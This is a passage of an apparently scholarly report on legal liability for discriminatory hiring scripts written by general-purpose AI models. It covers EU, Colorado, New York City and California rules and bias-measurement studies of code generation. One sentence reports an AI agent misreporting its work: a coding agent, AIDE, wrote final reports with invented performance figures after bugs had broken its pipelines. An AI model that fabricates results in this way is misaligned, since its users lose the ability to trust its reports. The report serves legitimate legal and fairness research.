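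### When a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25, an employer, like anyone else, also becomes a provider if it modifies the intended purpose of an existing AI system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk. The intended purpose is the use the original provider specified in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

Asking a coding assistant for a script probably does not trigger Article 25, since writing code is what the assistant is for. An employer that asks a chatbot to rank 200 résumés might trigger it if the provider offers the chatbot for drafting and research and excludes hiring, because the employer has arguably given the chatbot a new purpose. A small firm with a monthly subscription would then have the same duties as a company that makes hiring software. The firm could not realistically meet them, so Article 25 discourages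 this use of chatbots more than it shifts responsibility.

The original provider must normally cooperate with the new one and supply information and technical access. But Article 25 lifts that duty if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in a usage policy could leave the employer with all the duties, without any right to the information it needs to carry them out.

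Article 53 separately requires model developers to document their models. Developers must give companies that build a model into their own AI systems its usage policy and enough information to understand its abilities and limits. They must also keep more detailed records for regulators, covering their methods for detecting identifiable biases in the training data where applicable. These requirements benefit a vendor that builds a screening product on the model, but not the recruiter's employer, because its script does not contain the model.

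| How the employer uses the model | Colorado, from January 2027 | EU, from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Gets a script and runs it | Employer is a deployer, and the tool has no developer | Employer is provider and deployer, if the script is an AI system |
| Has a chatbot rank the résumés | Employer is a deployer, unless the chatbot is exempt | Employer may become the provider by changing the chatbot's purpose |
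| Buys screening software built on the model | Vendor is the developer, employer is the deployer | Vendor is the provider, employer is the deployer |

### A policy that everyone ignores

A developer could forbid the use of its model in hiring, learn that thousands of recruiters use it that way, and keep charging them for subscriptions. The policy would still carry considerable weight under both laws. Critics of the intended-use approach can fairly object that this lets a developer use its own policy to avoid responsibility for business it knows about and profits from.

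Supporters have a partial answer, because a policy is only one sign of what a product is for. Colorado's list also includes marketing, advertising and configuration, and the EU definition includes sales material. If a developer banned hiring decisions in its policy but published a tutorial on ranking applicants, the tutorial would document the banned use. But a developer can profit from recruiters without advertising to them. Trade guides such as Recruit2's already promote this use, and a guide that someone else wrote is poor evidence of the developer's intentions.

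Colorado's act may also leave other state claims open. It preserves any liability a developer has "separate and apart from liability under this section", and Colorado's discrimination law forbids any person, not just an employer, from aiding a discriminatory practice. An applicant could sue under that ban if the developer knew what a particular employer was doing. The developer would reply that, in any state discrimination suit over covered technology, the act limits its liability to uses it intended. A court has some reason to reject that argument, because accepting it would leave the preserved liability with little effect in discrimination cases. But the act's wording supports both sides.

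Making developers liable for every prohibited use they could have discovered would push them to monitor all their customers or refuse harmless requests. American trademark law takes a middle course. In *Inwood Laboratories v. Ives Laboratories* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is responsible if it keeps supplying a customer that it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing a trademark. In *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the company had to know about particular counterfeit listings or deliberately avoid finding out, and that a general awareness of counterfeits on its website was not enough.

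Applied to hiring, such a rule would protect a developer that knew only that some customers ranked applicants, but not one that received evidence about a particular employer's rankings and left the account open. Neither Colorado's act nor the AI Act contains this rule, though legislators could add it and keep intended use as the starting point. The rule would do little about the recruiter's gap script, because probably nobody would report a script that only the employer had seen.

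## Whether hiring audits reach code written on request

Most rejected applicants never learn that a script exists, so nobody will be held responsible for it unless someone finds the problem. To help find such problems, New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, requires employers to test certain hiring tools every year, even if no one has complained. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, the law was the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

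### What New York City requires

An employer or employment agency may not use an "automated employment decision tool" in the city unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer has this duty even if a vendor made the tool. A vendor's customers can share an audit based on their combined data, but the recruiter's firm is the only user of its script, so it would have to commission its own. The law places no duty on the company that trained the general-purpose model.

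The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines who counts as an independent auditor. It disqualifies anyone who was involved in using, developing or distributing the tool, who works for the employer or vendor during the audit, or who has a direct or material financial interest in either. This excludes the recruiter and her colleagues. The auditor must also be "a person or group", so the firm can't ask the coding assistant to audit its own work.

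But employers still choose and pay their auditors. A public commenter on the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* page warned that auditors have their own economic interests and might favour large clients. The commenter wanted the city to regulate auditors too, but the final rule has no licensing scheme.

The auditor compares results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must then post a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, and each group's rate and impact ratio. The summary must also give the number of people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown.

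The employer must notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, though the rule does not require the employer to provide one. NYU Langone, a hospital group that had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in a year, complained that this wait would prolong staff shortages. The wait would also remove much of the appeal of a script that a recruiter can get from a model in an afternoon.

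The statute sets a maximum fine of $500 for a first violation. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) gives a maximum of $1,500 per violation per day for later ones. A firm that ran an unaudited script on one afternoon would therefore owe at most $500 for the missing audit, but each applicant it failed to notify could count as a further violation.

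### The arithmetic for scores

When a tool scores people, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates each group's scoring rate, meaning the share of the group that scored above the median. Suppose 68 of 120 men and 32 of 80 women do so. The rates are 56.7% and 40%, and the impact ratio is:

$$\frac{32/80}{68/120} = \frac{0.400}{0.567} \approx 0.71$$

A ratio of 0.71 is below the four-fifths that federal agencies use as a rule of thumb, but Local Law 144 sets no passing mark. The employer could publish the ratio and keep using the script without violating the city's audit law. It would still risk a Title VII claim, because the published figure would give a rejected applicant evidence that she could hardly have obtained herself.

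The median is an odd place to measure, since few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose 60 of the 120 men and 40 of the 80 women score above the median. Both rates are 50%, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the recruiter then interviews the top 20, and 18 of them are men, the selection rates are 15% for men and 2.5% for women, a ratio of 0.17. Holistic AI, a company that audits AI systems, had warned the city in a comment that the measure could be misleading when the distribution of scores has two peaks.

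The rule requires selection rates instead if the tool itself picks who moves forward. The auditor would have to report 0.17 if the recruiter's script ended with a line of code that kept only the first 20 names, but could report 1.00 for the same interviews if the script printed the whole ranking and the recruiter applied the cutoff by hand.

### Whether the three scripts count

Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* quotes the statute's definition of a covered tool. The definition covers programs that score, classify or recommend people and that derive from AI, machine learning, data analytics or statistical modelling. On its own, this definition seems to include any scoring script that a language model wrote.

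The department's rule is narrower. It defines the four technologies together as techniques that generate a prediction or classification and for which "a computer at least in part identifies the inputs" and their relative importance in order to improve accuracy.

The trained script meets this definition because the computer sets the weights to reproduce past hiring decisions as closely as possible. Here the general-purpose model also chose the input columns, which matters because an employer might object that training chooses the weights but not the inputs.

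The bonus and gap scripts are harder to classify. The applicant argues that a language model runs on a computer, and that the model picked the columns, the two points per year of experience and the ten-point penalty. The rule's examples of a prediction include "an assessment of a candidate's fit", which reasonably describes a score that ranks applicants from best to worst.

The employer would reply that the model wrote numbers that looked plausible for that kind of script, as a hurried person might, and did not choose them "to improve the accuracy" of anything. The model had no records of how earlier employees performed and never compared one penalty with another.

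An earlier draft of the rule would have settled the question in the employer's favour. It had a third condition, that the inputs and parameters be refined through cross-validation or with training and testing data, which are standard ways of checking a statistical model against known outcomes. A penalty guessed by a language model would not have met this condition. The city removed the condition from the final rule, saying it wanted to expand the definition's scope.

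It therefore seems slightly better to read the rule as covering the script. The recruiter wanted the best applicants at the top and left the method to a computer, so the purpose was to improve the ranking, even if nobody measured the result. But the employer's argument is reasonable, because the city first proposed its rule in September 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and the final version does not mention code that a model writes for someone else to run. If the recruiter had set every number and asked the model only to translate her formula into Python, the script would fall outside the rule.

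A tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the rule, it does so only if the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means. The tool meets this test if a recruiter interviews the 20 highest scorers, but not if the recruiter reads all 200 applications and treats the score as one of several equal factors. Colorado's new act sets a much lower threshold, because the output need only have more than a trivial effect on the decision.

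Each employer makes these judgements about its own tools and doesn't have to report them to anyone. A small firm whose recruiter wrote a script with a chatbot may not realise there is a judgement to make.

### How many employers post an audit

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked what 391 employers had posted. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%).

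These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may have used no automated tool, and others may have decided that the law did not cover the tool they used. An outsider who finds no audit on a company's website cannot tell these cases from a violation.

Nearly all the audits that the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers' discretion could also explain the pattern. A firm that receives a bad result can stop using the tool, or conclude that the law never applied to it, and publish nothing. The published audits are therefore a poor guide to hiring tools in general, and an even poorer guide to home-made scripts.

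### The state's review of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how the department enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors judged the department's enforcement system ineffective, according to DLA Piper.

The department mostly waited for complaints, and it received only two by the auditors' count, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). The complaints process may be part of the reason. When the auditors called 311, the city's information line, to report problems with hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

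The department had also reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations, which the department has not confirmed. These concerned audit quality, auditor independence, the data and methods, and how employers posted the results.

How the department chose the companies matters more for the recruiter's script than the difference between one and 17. It took the 32 names from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed employers that had published audits, so it checked only firms that had already done something to comply. An employer that ran an unaudited script and posted nothing could not have been on the list.

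Mayuga (2025), the department's commissioner at the time, had told a city council committee in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that her agency was not expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for it. The department replied to the comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising clearer instructions for complaints and more technical help from the city's technology office. But it declined to develop ways to find violations that nobody had reported, the change that would matter most for scripts kept on an employer's own computer.

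### Changes in the city since the review

WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded the department's budget, staff and technical capacity. The new commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority. WilmerHale advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) warns employers not to mistake quiet enforcement for low risk.

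The city council has been slower to act on private employers. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring. According to intro.nyc's summary, *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026), a bill that Council Member Julie Won introduced in May would create an office of AI oversight inside the department. The office would run an online portal for complaints and recommend enforcement actions. A portal would fix the misdirected telephone calls, but an applicant can use it only if she suspects that software rejected her.

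### California's rules on tests and records

California's employment regulations of October 2025 make bias testing relevant to a discrimination claim or to the employer's defence, but they do not require an audit. A court can consider whether the employer tested its system for bias and, if so, how well and how recently it did so, what it found and how it responded. Connecticut has since adopted a similar rule on evidence of testing.

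The regulations cover any computational process that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one, so all three scripts qualify no matter who or what chose the weights. Employers must keep related records for four years, including the system's inputs and outputs and any data used to develop or customise it for that employer.

For the gap script, this means keeping the spreadsheet and the scores. For the trained script, it also means keeping the old hiring decisions used to set its weights. The duty arguably extends to the recruiter's conversation with the model, since that is how the firm developed its tool. With these records and the script, an applicant's lawyer could delete the ten-point deduction and count the applicants who would have passed without it.

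The records are useful only after somebody sues or investigates, whereas New York's audit is supposed to happen beforehand. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (July 2026) described increasingly complex obligations for employers in the state. A firm that doesn't think of a recruiter's script as a regulated system may well delete it after filling the vacancy.

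### What an audit of results misses

New York's audit covers a tool's results and does not require the auditor to examine the code. Small groups limit what those results can show. The city's worked example has 168 applicants whose sex and race are both known. Only 12 are Asian women, and three of them score above the median. Their impact ratio is 0.33, and one more woman above the median would raise it to 0.44. The recruiter's 200 applicants would fall into as many as 14 groups by sex and race, averaging about 14 people each.

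The rule lets an auditor use test data if the employer has too little historical data for a statistically significant audit. A new script has no history, so its first audit would have to rely on test data. The result would depend on the people in that data. If someone invents a spreadsheet in which men and women have equally long career gaps, the gap script will score a perfect 1.00. The employer must publish how it obtained the data, but few applicants would notice the flaw from a summary.

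An audit can even miss the five points for being male. Suppose the women who apply have, on average, one more of the required skills than the men. Each skill is worth five points, so the bonus makes the two groups' average scores about even. The audit reports no problem, although the script scores every woman five points lower than a man with the same record.

Scripts also change more easily than products. An employer can audit a vendor's tool in January and use much the same tool in June. A recruiter may ask the model for a new script for each vacancy, or raise the penalty for employment gaps from ten points to twenty. The audit rule doesn't define how much a script must change to count as a new tool. If every new script needs its own audit, a firm that writes one for each of 30 vacancies needs 30 audits. If all the scripts count as one tool, the published figures may come from a script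 the firm no longer uses.

The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability. GPT-4's function that favoured candidates between 30 and 50 could therefore receive excellent ratios for men and women of every race while marking down everyone over 50. A career-gap penalty could also receive excellent ratios while marking down people who have been ill.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) studied the audits employers had published under the law and found them inadequate for evaluating potential bias.

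### What reading the code adds

One commenter on the city's draft rule pointed out that a person who rejects a résumé after skimming it for ten seconds leaves no record of the reason. If a script rejects résumés using an explicit rule, someone can find that rule by reading the code, even if no one has applied.

| Script | Comparing results by sex and race | Reading the code |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus | Shows a disparity, unless the groups differ in a way that hides it | Shows the five points for men |
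| Gap | Shows a disparity if there are enough applicants, but not its cause | Shows the penalty, but not whom it affects |
| Trained | Shows a disparity if there are enough applicants | Shows that sex is an input, but not how much it counts |
| Age limits of 30 and 50 | Shows nothing about age | Shows both limits |

A reviewer can also reread the script whenever it changes. Reading works less well as the rules become less direct. For the gap and trained scripts, somebody also has to run the program and compare the results.

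New York's rule sets out what an audit must contain "at a minimum", so an auditor may also read the code. A competent reviewer could read the recruiter's script in a few minutes, so requiring that review would add very little to the cost of the audit.

### Ajunwa's case for mandatory audits

The legal scholar Ifeoma Ajunwa proposed compulsory audits in *An Auditing Imperative for Automated Hiring Systems* (2021), before New York passed its law. She argues that automation makes discrimination easier to commit and harder to see. Applicants must prove a case about software they cannot inspect, and companies can use intellectual-property law to prevent inspection. Since lawsuits will rarely expose discrimination, she would require employers to check for it. She compares this with the audits that American law already requires for workplace safety and company accounts.

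Ajunwa's plan combines internal and external audits. As described in The Regulatory Review's *Combatting Discrimination in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023), employers would remove each applicant's race, gender and age from the application before passing it on, and store those details in a separate database for measuring disparate impact. The EEOC could serve as the outside auditor and certify systems before companies deploy them, or Congress could assign the oversight to a non-governmental body. In an earlier version of her article, *The Auditing Imperative for Automated Hiring* (2019), Ajunwa also warned of "algorithmic blackballing", in which the data that hiring systems collect about a person could repeatedly block that person's later applications.

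Separating the data would help the recruiter's applicants more than New York's audit does. If the spreadsheet had had no column for sex, the model would have had no reason to write the bonus. The plan would also separate out age. Certification is less practical, because no agency could examine every script a recruiter gets from a chatbot before she runs it. The EEOC is also an unlikely auditor at present, because it has stopped pursuing disparate-impact cases.

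Critics of audits mostly object to relying on them. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* examines early audits of hiring systems and the incentives behind them, and argues that auditing alone will not create accountability. The ACLU of Florida accepts that public audits can inform applicants, researchers and regulators, but warns that companies can game a badly designed audit or treat it as a formality, which may lend legitimacy to a discriminatory system.

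New York's experience supports the critics' objections to how audits are designed. An employer there can choose its auditor, test invented applicants, leave out age and publish a ratio measured at a point unrelated to whom it interviews. This doesn't refute Ajunwa, who wanted government oversight and records that outsiders could check. Her internal audit also suits home-made code better than a yearly outside audit, because a firm can repeat it each time a recruiter asks for a new script, provided the firm knows about the script.

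## How often models write discriminatory code without being asked to

How often general-purpose models write discriminatory rules affects both the risk to a firm that never checks its recruiters' scripts and who is at fault. If a model added points for being male only when a user pressed for it, as Piantadosi pressed ChatGPT, most of the blame would lie with the user, but the developer would bear more of it if the model did so in reply to ordinary requests. Since 2023 researchers have measured how often this happens by asking models for many short programs about people and counting the biased ones.

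### Two ways to count

The usual measure is the Code Bias Score, the share of generated functions that use a protected trait:

$$\text{CBS} = \frac{N_b}{N} \times 100$$

*N* is the number of functions the model wrote, and *N_b* is the number that use the trait. If a model writes 100 ranking functions and 30 of them give men extra points, its score for sex is 30%.

Researchers have to decide what counts as using a trait. They can read the code to see whether the trait influences the result, or they can use the swap test, which a small firm could run on its own spreadsheet. The test changes one trait, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the result changes. Researchers who use it often call the share of functions that fail a Code Bias Score too, so two papers can use that name for different quantities.

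Both methods catch the bonus script, but they can give different results for the trained script. A reader will see `is_male` in the list of columns, while the change-one-trait test can't be run until someone trains the script on real records. If the employer had always treated men and women alike, the weight on sex would be close to zero, and changing an applicant's sex would barely change the score. Neither method catches the gap script, which contains no reference to sex.

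### The early tests and their leading prompts

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced the score in *Uncovering and Quantifying Social Biases in Code Generation*. They showed each model two finished functions, one that picked out bad cars and one that picked out delicious apples, and then gave it the opening line of a third to complete, such as `find_disgusting_people(people, ethnicity)`. One model completed that function by selecting everyone whose ethnicity was Hispanic. Codex, the OpenAI model then behind the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, wrote biased code 82.64% of the time, according to a classifier the researchers had trained.

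A prompt like this leaves little room for a fair answer, because it gives the model only ethnicity to judge people by. Kinder adjectives made no difference. Codex scored 82.38% with positive words such as "superb" and 84.01% with comparisons such as "better" and "worse", which suggests that the prompt's format affected the result more than the insult did. The experiment shows that these models would finish a discriminatory function someone else had started, but it is much weaker evidence of how often they would write one without being asked to.

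*Bias Testing and Mitigation in LLM-based Code Generation*, which reported the GPT-4 function favouring people between 30 and 50, used requests closer to those a recruiter would make. Its 334 prompts, 134 of them about employment, each describe a task and tell the model that it "may choose" from a list of attributes that includes age and gender. The researchers removed prompts that pushed the model towards bias, then ran the resulting functions, changing one trait at a time. Of GPT-4's functions, 38.92% gave different results by gender and 39.52% by age, but only 2.99% by race.

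They also sent every prompt five times. GPT-4 wrote a gender-biased function at least once for 74.55% of the prompts, and on all five attempts for 9.58%. If every prompt had the same 38.92% chance of producing one on each attempt, those figures would have been about 91% and 1%. The bias was therefore concentrated in certain requests, so the task or its wording matters. Chance matters too, since most prompts produced a biased function on some attempts and a clean one on others. Two recruiters could therefore send the same request and only one of them get a biased script.

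### More neutral requests

In *Bias Unveiled*, Ling, Rabbi and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the remaining hints. Their test, Solar, has 343 tasks, 50 of them about who is suited to an occupation. Each prompt defines a person with fields for demographic traits and for relevant facts, such as degree subject and communication skills if the job is journalism. The model then completes a function that the prompt describes in neutral terms. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, wrote one function that accepted journalism graduates unless they were transgender.

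The four models they tested wrote biased code between 28.34% and 60.58% of the time. Those totals overstate the legal problem, because they include education and employment status, which U.S. employment law does not generally protect. The scores for single traits are lower:

| Model | Gender | Race | Age | Employment status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (OpenAI) | 20.93% | 19.42% | 31.25% | 33.24% |
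| codechat-bison (Google) | 14.69% | 10.44% | 21.81% | 10.44% |
| CodeLlama 70B (Meta) | 10.90% | 7.81% | 10.50% | 17.49% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 5.25% | 4.31% | 14.69% | 22.74% |

The models also favoured different groups. When race affected the result, GPT-3.5 leaned towards Black people, codechat-bison towards white people, CodeLlama towards Asian people, and Claude 3 Haiku towards Hispanic and Asian people. A firm could exclude different applicants by switching assistants, and Title VII would forbid all of these preferences.

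*FairCoder* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked at hiring more closely, testing 11 models with prompts for 540 occupations. Each prompt shows an unbiased scoring function and asks for a similar one for a named job, with gender, race or age listed among ordinary qualifications. This is still somewhat leading, because the example function adds or subtracts points for each attribute it lists, and a model that imitates it will do the same with gender.

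Most of the models favoured younger candidates, and age bias was more common in hiring than race or gender bias. For male-dominated jobs, CodeLlama tended to follow the stereotype, while the GPT models wrote functions that gave women extra points, with the explanation that this promoted diversity. An employer that ran such a function would be treating men differently because of their sex, so the explanation would not help the employer.

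The study's measure, FairScore, is a poor guide to legal risk. A model gets a high score if it leaves the trait out, or if its preferences balance across groups. Suppose a model answers the same request ten times, and five of its functions give men extra points while the other five give women the same number of extra points. Its preferences balance, so it gets the top score of 1, although all ten functions discriminate. GPT-4o's score of 0.86 for function writing therefore doesn't mean that 86% of its functions were fair.

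### The gap between if-statements and trained scripts

Nearly all of these tests concern explicit rules like the one in the bonus script. *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines* (April 2026) compares such rules with code like the trained script, which programmers call a machine-learning pipeline.

The main experiment covered ten models and seven datasets. The task closest to hiring was predicting employees' performance. Others included predicting creditworthiness, insurance charges and whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. Each prompt described the task and listed, in random order, columns the model could use. In half of the experiment, the models were told to write if-then rules, and in the other half to use a trained method such as logistic regression. Another language model then read the code and listed the columns that influenced the prediction. It was correct about 98% of the time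 on 126 samples that a researcher had labelled by hand.

On average, a sensitive attribute offered in the prompt influenced 58.7% of the functions with if-then rules and 88.3% of the pipelines. These figures come from the body of the paper; the abstract gives 59.2% and 87.7%. Even Gemma 3 27B, the model with the lowest rate for pipelines, included sensitive attributes in 71.2% of them. The sensitive attributes are mostly race, sex and age, but they also include city and region, which the law does not protect as such.

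The researchers tested whether the models simply use every column they see by adding three irrelevant ones to every dataset: an ID number, a favourite colour and a favourite prime number. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B kept 89.1% of the sensitive attributes and only 11.0% of the irrelevant ones. The paper calls this a "deliberate choice", which overstates the result. The prompt told the models to use only useful attributes, and the control shows that they treated race and sex as useful for prediction. A favourite prime number is also easy to reject, so the control doesn't show how the models would handle a weakly relevant column.

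The difference between the two kinds of code is largest for some of the most sensitive traits. In the income task, Qwen2.5 Coder 32B, an open-weight model, showed no significant use of race in its if-then rules but included race in 94% of its pipelines. Models may have learned to avoid writing a line that openly penalises Black people without learning to leave race out of a list of inputs, which may explain why GPT-4 so rarely wrote rules about race in the earlier study. Models can recognise the problem. When they were asked whether a piece of code used sensitive attributes, their average accuracy was almost the same for if-then rules and pipelines.

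Giving a model more legitimate columns reduced its use of sensitive attributes only when it wrote if-then rules. In the crime-rate dataset, Llama 3.3 70B's rules used sensitive attributes in 90% of cases when it had five other columns and in 20% when it had ninety. For pipelines, the figures were 95% and 93%. The recruiter's spreadsheet has only four columns, so it is closer to the riskier five-column case.

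### How much the wording of the request matters

The same researchers tried adding instructions to the prompt. The first row below covers all ten models, and the others are averages of the scores the paper gives for nine of them:

| Instruction added | If-then rules | Trained pipelines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 88% |
| Avoid biased code | 58% | 90% |
| Avoid biased code, and think step by step | 48% | 82% |
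| Avoid sensitive attributes | 47% | 66% |
| Avoid sensitive attributes, and think step by step | 41% | 58% |

A general request for unbiased code had almost no effect. Naming the forbidden columns worked far better in a separate test of four models. Llama 3.3 70B's use of sensitive attributes fell from 89.1% of cases to 4.2%, and two other large models also fell below 10%. The fourth, a much smaller model, still used them in 76.2% of cases.

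Chen, Tang and Storer (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in GPT-4o, one of the two models they tested. In June 2026 they reported on functions for judging credit risk, income and the likelihood of reoffending. They ran 100 functions per task and prompt on records of real people, changed one trait at a time, and counted a function as biased if the decision changed for enough people, with a threshold of 10%. GPT-4o's results depended heavily on the prompt:

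| Task and trait | Told to choose the essential columns | First asked what information it needs | Told that the trait is protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit: sex | 21% | 1% | 0% |
| Income: sex | 78% | 36% | 0% |
| Income: age | 99% | 93% | 0% |
| Income: race | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Reoffending: sex | 74% | 58% | 0% |
| Reoffending: race | 7% | 80% | 0% |

When the prompt told GPT-4o to use every column, sex affected 62% of the credit functions, about three times the share when the model could choose which columns to use. Asking the model to think first about what it needed usually helped, but it made the result much worse for race in the reoffending task. Google's Gemini, tested only with the first prompt in the table, gave similar results there, with 84% of its income functions depending on sex.

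The 10% threshold makes these figures legally conservative. Chen and colleagues adapted it from the four-fifths rule, which compares groups' pass rates, but a disparate-treatment claim needs only one person whom the employer treated differently because of a protected trait. If changing an applicant's sex altered the decision for 8% of applicants, the function would not count as biased in the study, but a woman among that 8% could still sue.

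Vague instructions to be fair can make a model's code more biased. When Ling and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to think step by step and consider the condition carefully "to ensure fairness", its overall bias score rose from 60.58% to 72.65%. In the extended version of their work, *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code*, the same sentence raised codechat-bison's score from 40.06% to 55.51%, though CodeLlama's fell slightly.

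That version also varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Lowering it from 1.0 to 0.2 raised CodeLlama's score from about 28% to 65%, but cut codechat-bison's from 40% to 19%. A recruiter using an ordinary chatbot normally can't see or change this setting. The company that runs the chatbot chooses it, so part of the risk doesn't depend on what the user asks for.

In its defense, a developer can point out that one sentence naming the protected columns would have prevented most of the problem. But the effect of that sentence also shows that the larger models could write the code without those columns, and used them because nobody had told them not to. The developer is better placed to give that instruction, since a recruiter who has never thought about proxies or protected traits won't know to type it. This argument is strongest for sex and race, which hardly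 any employer could lawfully use to score applicants.

### Models that reason and agents that build the whole pipeline

Newer models often write out their reasoning before they answer. In August 2026, Sun and colleagues tested these models and older ones told to think step by step on the FairCoder tasks. Reasoning lowered the average share of biased functions from 64% to 40%, but the functions that remained biased were no less biased than before. The models trained to reason benefited less than the older models that were only told to. Sometimes biased code followed unbiased reasoning, so a recruiter could read a sensible explanation and still receive the bonus script. Together with GPT-3.5's worse results in Solar, this suggests that reasoning helps on average but is not a dependable safeguard.

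Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026), in *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, tested agents that build an entire pipeline from a dataset and a plain request. The task was to detect skin cancer in photographs, and the data included each patient's skin tone. When the request did not mention fairness, Amazon's agent MLZero used skin tone as an input in about half of its seven runs. A second agent, AIDE, never used it. Both agents' pipelines were less accurate and performed less evenly across skin tones than the best expert-written pipeline.

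Skin tone can be medically relevant, so the rates are weak evidence about hiring. The study is still useful because it measured how well the finished pipelines worked for different groups. AIDE did not use skin tone, but its pipelines still worked better for some groups than for others. When AIDE received detailed fairness instructions, all of its pipelines included a step meant to correct the imbalance, often by giving some patients' records more weight, but the gap did not close.

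In some of AIDE's early runs, bugs broke every pipeline, but the agent still wrote final reports with invented performance figures. An employer that asks a coding agent whether its ranking script is fair should therefore ask to see the test and rerun it.

### The limits of these tests

In all of these experiments, the researchers gave the model the protected trait. The figures are therefore relevant to the recruiter who pasted in a column headed "sex", but they do not apply to a recruiter who keeps sex, race and age out of the file.

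The tests also leave out the strongest models of late 2026. The newest OpenAI model in any of them is GPT-5 Mini, a small model from 2025, and most of the others are older or open-weight models. The 88.3% figure therefore can't be taken as the rate for today's assistants. Still, better models may not have solved the problem. Liu and colleagues found more bias in larger models, and in the 2026 comparison of seven datasets, the best model in one family was a medium-sized one. Testing current models would not cost a developer much, since all the experiments in *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* cost about $889 in model fees.

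None of this research examined employers' use of model-written scripts. There appears to be no documented case of an employer rejecting real applicants with code that a general-purpose model had made discriminatory. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since few people outside the employer would see such a script.

### From scores to legal claims

A function that adds points for sex or race is evidence of disparate treatment. If an employer runs it on applicants, the applicants can rely on the rule itself, though a court would still have to decide whether an employer that never read the rule acted "because of" the trait. A published Code Bias Score would add little to that case, because it measures what a model tends to write rather than what this employer ran. It could matter more in a claim that a developer failed to take reasonable care, because a developer whose model had done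 badly in several published tests would struggle to argue that such a function was unforeseeable.

The high score for trained pipelines doesn't show how much weight the scripts would give sex, because none of the pipeline tests on hiring data trained them to find out. *Manhart* counts against any script that includes `is_male`, but an applicant would need the fitted weights, or a second run with her sex changed, to show that the column had affected her.

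The evidence is thinnest on proxies. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), a paper on automated decisions in areas such as lending, lists surnames, occupations and zip codes among the facts that can carry the same information as a protected trait. Studies of generated code have barely measured rules that use proxies. The nearest result is in Solar, where three of the four models used employment status more often than gender, sometimes in code that favored employed people over unemployed ones. A rule against unemployed people resembles the career-gap penalty, and a rule against retired people would mainly disadvantage older applicants.

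A Code Bias Score doesn't measure whom such a rule excludes or whether the employer can justify it. To find out whom it excludes, researchers could ask current models for several hundred hiring scripts, run them on the same realistic pool of applicants and compare the selection rates of men and women. That test would catch the script that rejects applicants for career gaps. Until someone runs it, a woman rejected for a career gap will have to compile her statistics from the employer's records.

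## What can be fixed inside the model, and what scholars conclude

A developer whose model writes discriminatory hiring scripts can try to change the model itself or add checks that catch the scripts before a user receives them. How well these measures work matters for liability because one argument against holding developers liable is that they cannot fix the problem for every customer. Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025) reached that conclusion in *Breaking Down Bias* after trying to remove racial bias from inside a model.

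### Switching off neurons in a small model

The researchers used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, and asked it for advice about people with different names. In a typical prompt, a user wants to buy a bicycle from Jamal Washington, or from Hunter Becker, and asks what to offer in dollars. They chose 64 names that people strongly associate with Black or white Americans and ran each prompt 100 times. Their measure of bias is the standardized mean difference:

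$$\text{SMD} = \frac{\bar{X}_{\text{Black}} - \bar{X}_{\text{white}}}{s}$$

The top of the fraction is the difference between the average answers for the two groups of names, and *s* is the standard deviation of the answers. The unmodified model's average score over ten products was about −0.59. If its suggested prices for a product had a standard deviation of $100, its suggested offers would average $59 less for Black sellers than for white sellers.

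The researchers then looked for the neurons responsible. A neuron is a small unit in the network that passes on a number, and the more strongly it fires, the more it can affect the answer. They found and removed neurons in four steps:

1. For each prompt, they multiplied each neuron's activity by the weights on its output and added up the results over all the words.
2. They ranked the neurons by their average score, once for Black names and once for white names.
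3. They took the top 40% for Black names and dropped any that were also in the top 35% for white names.
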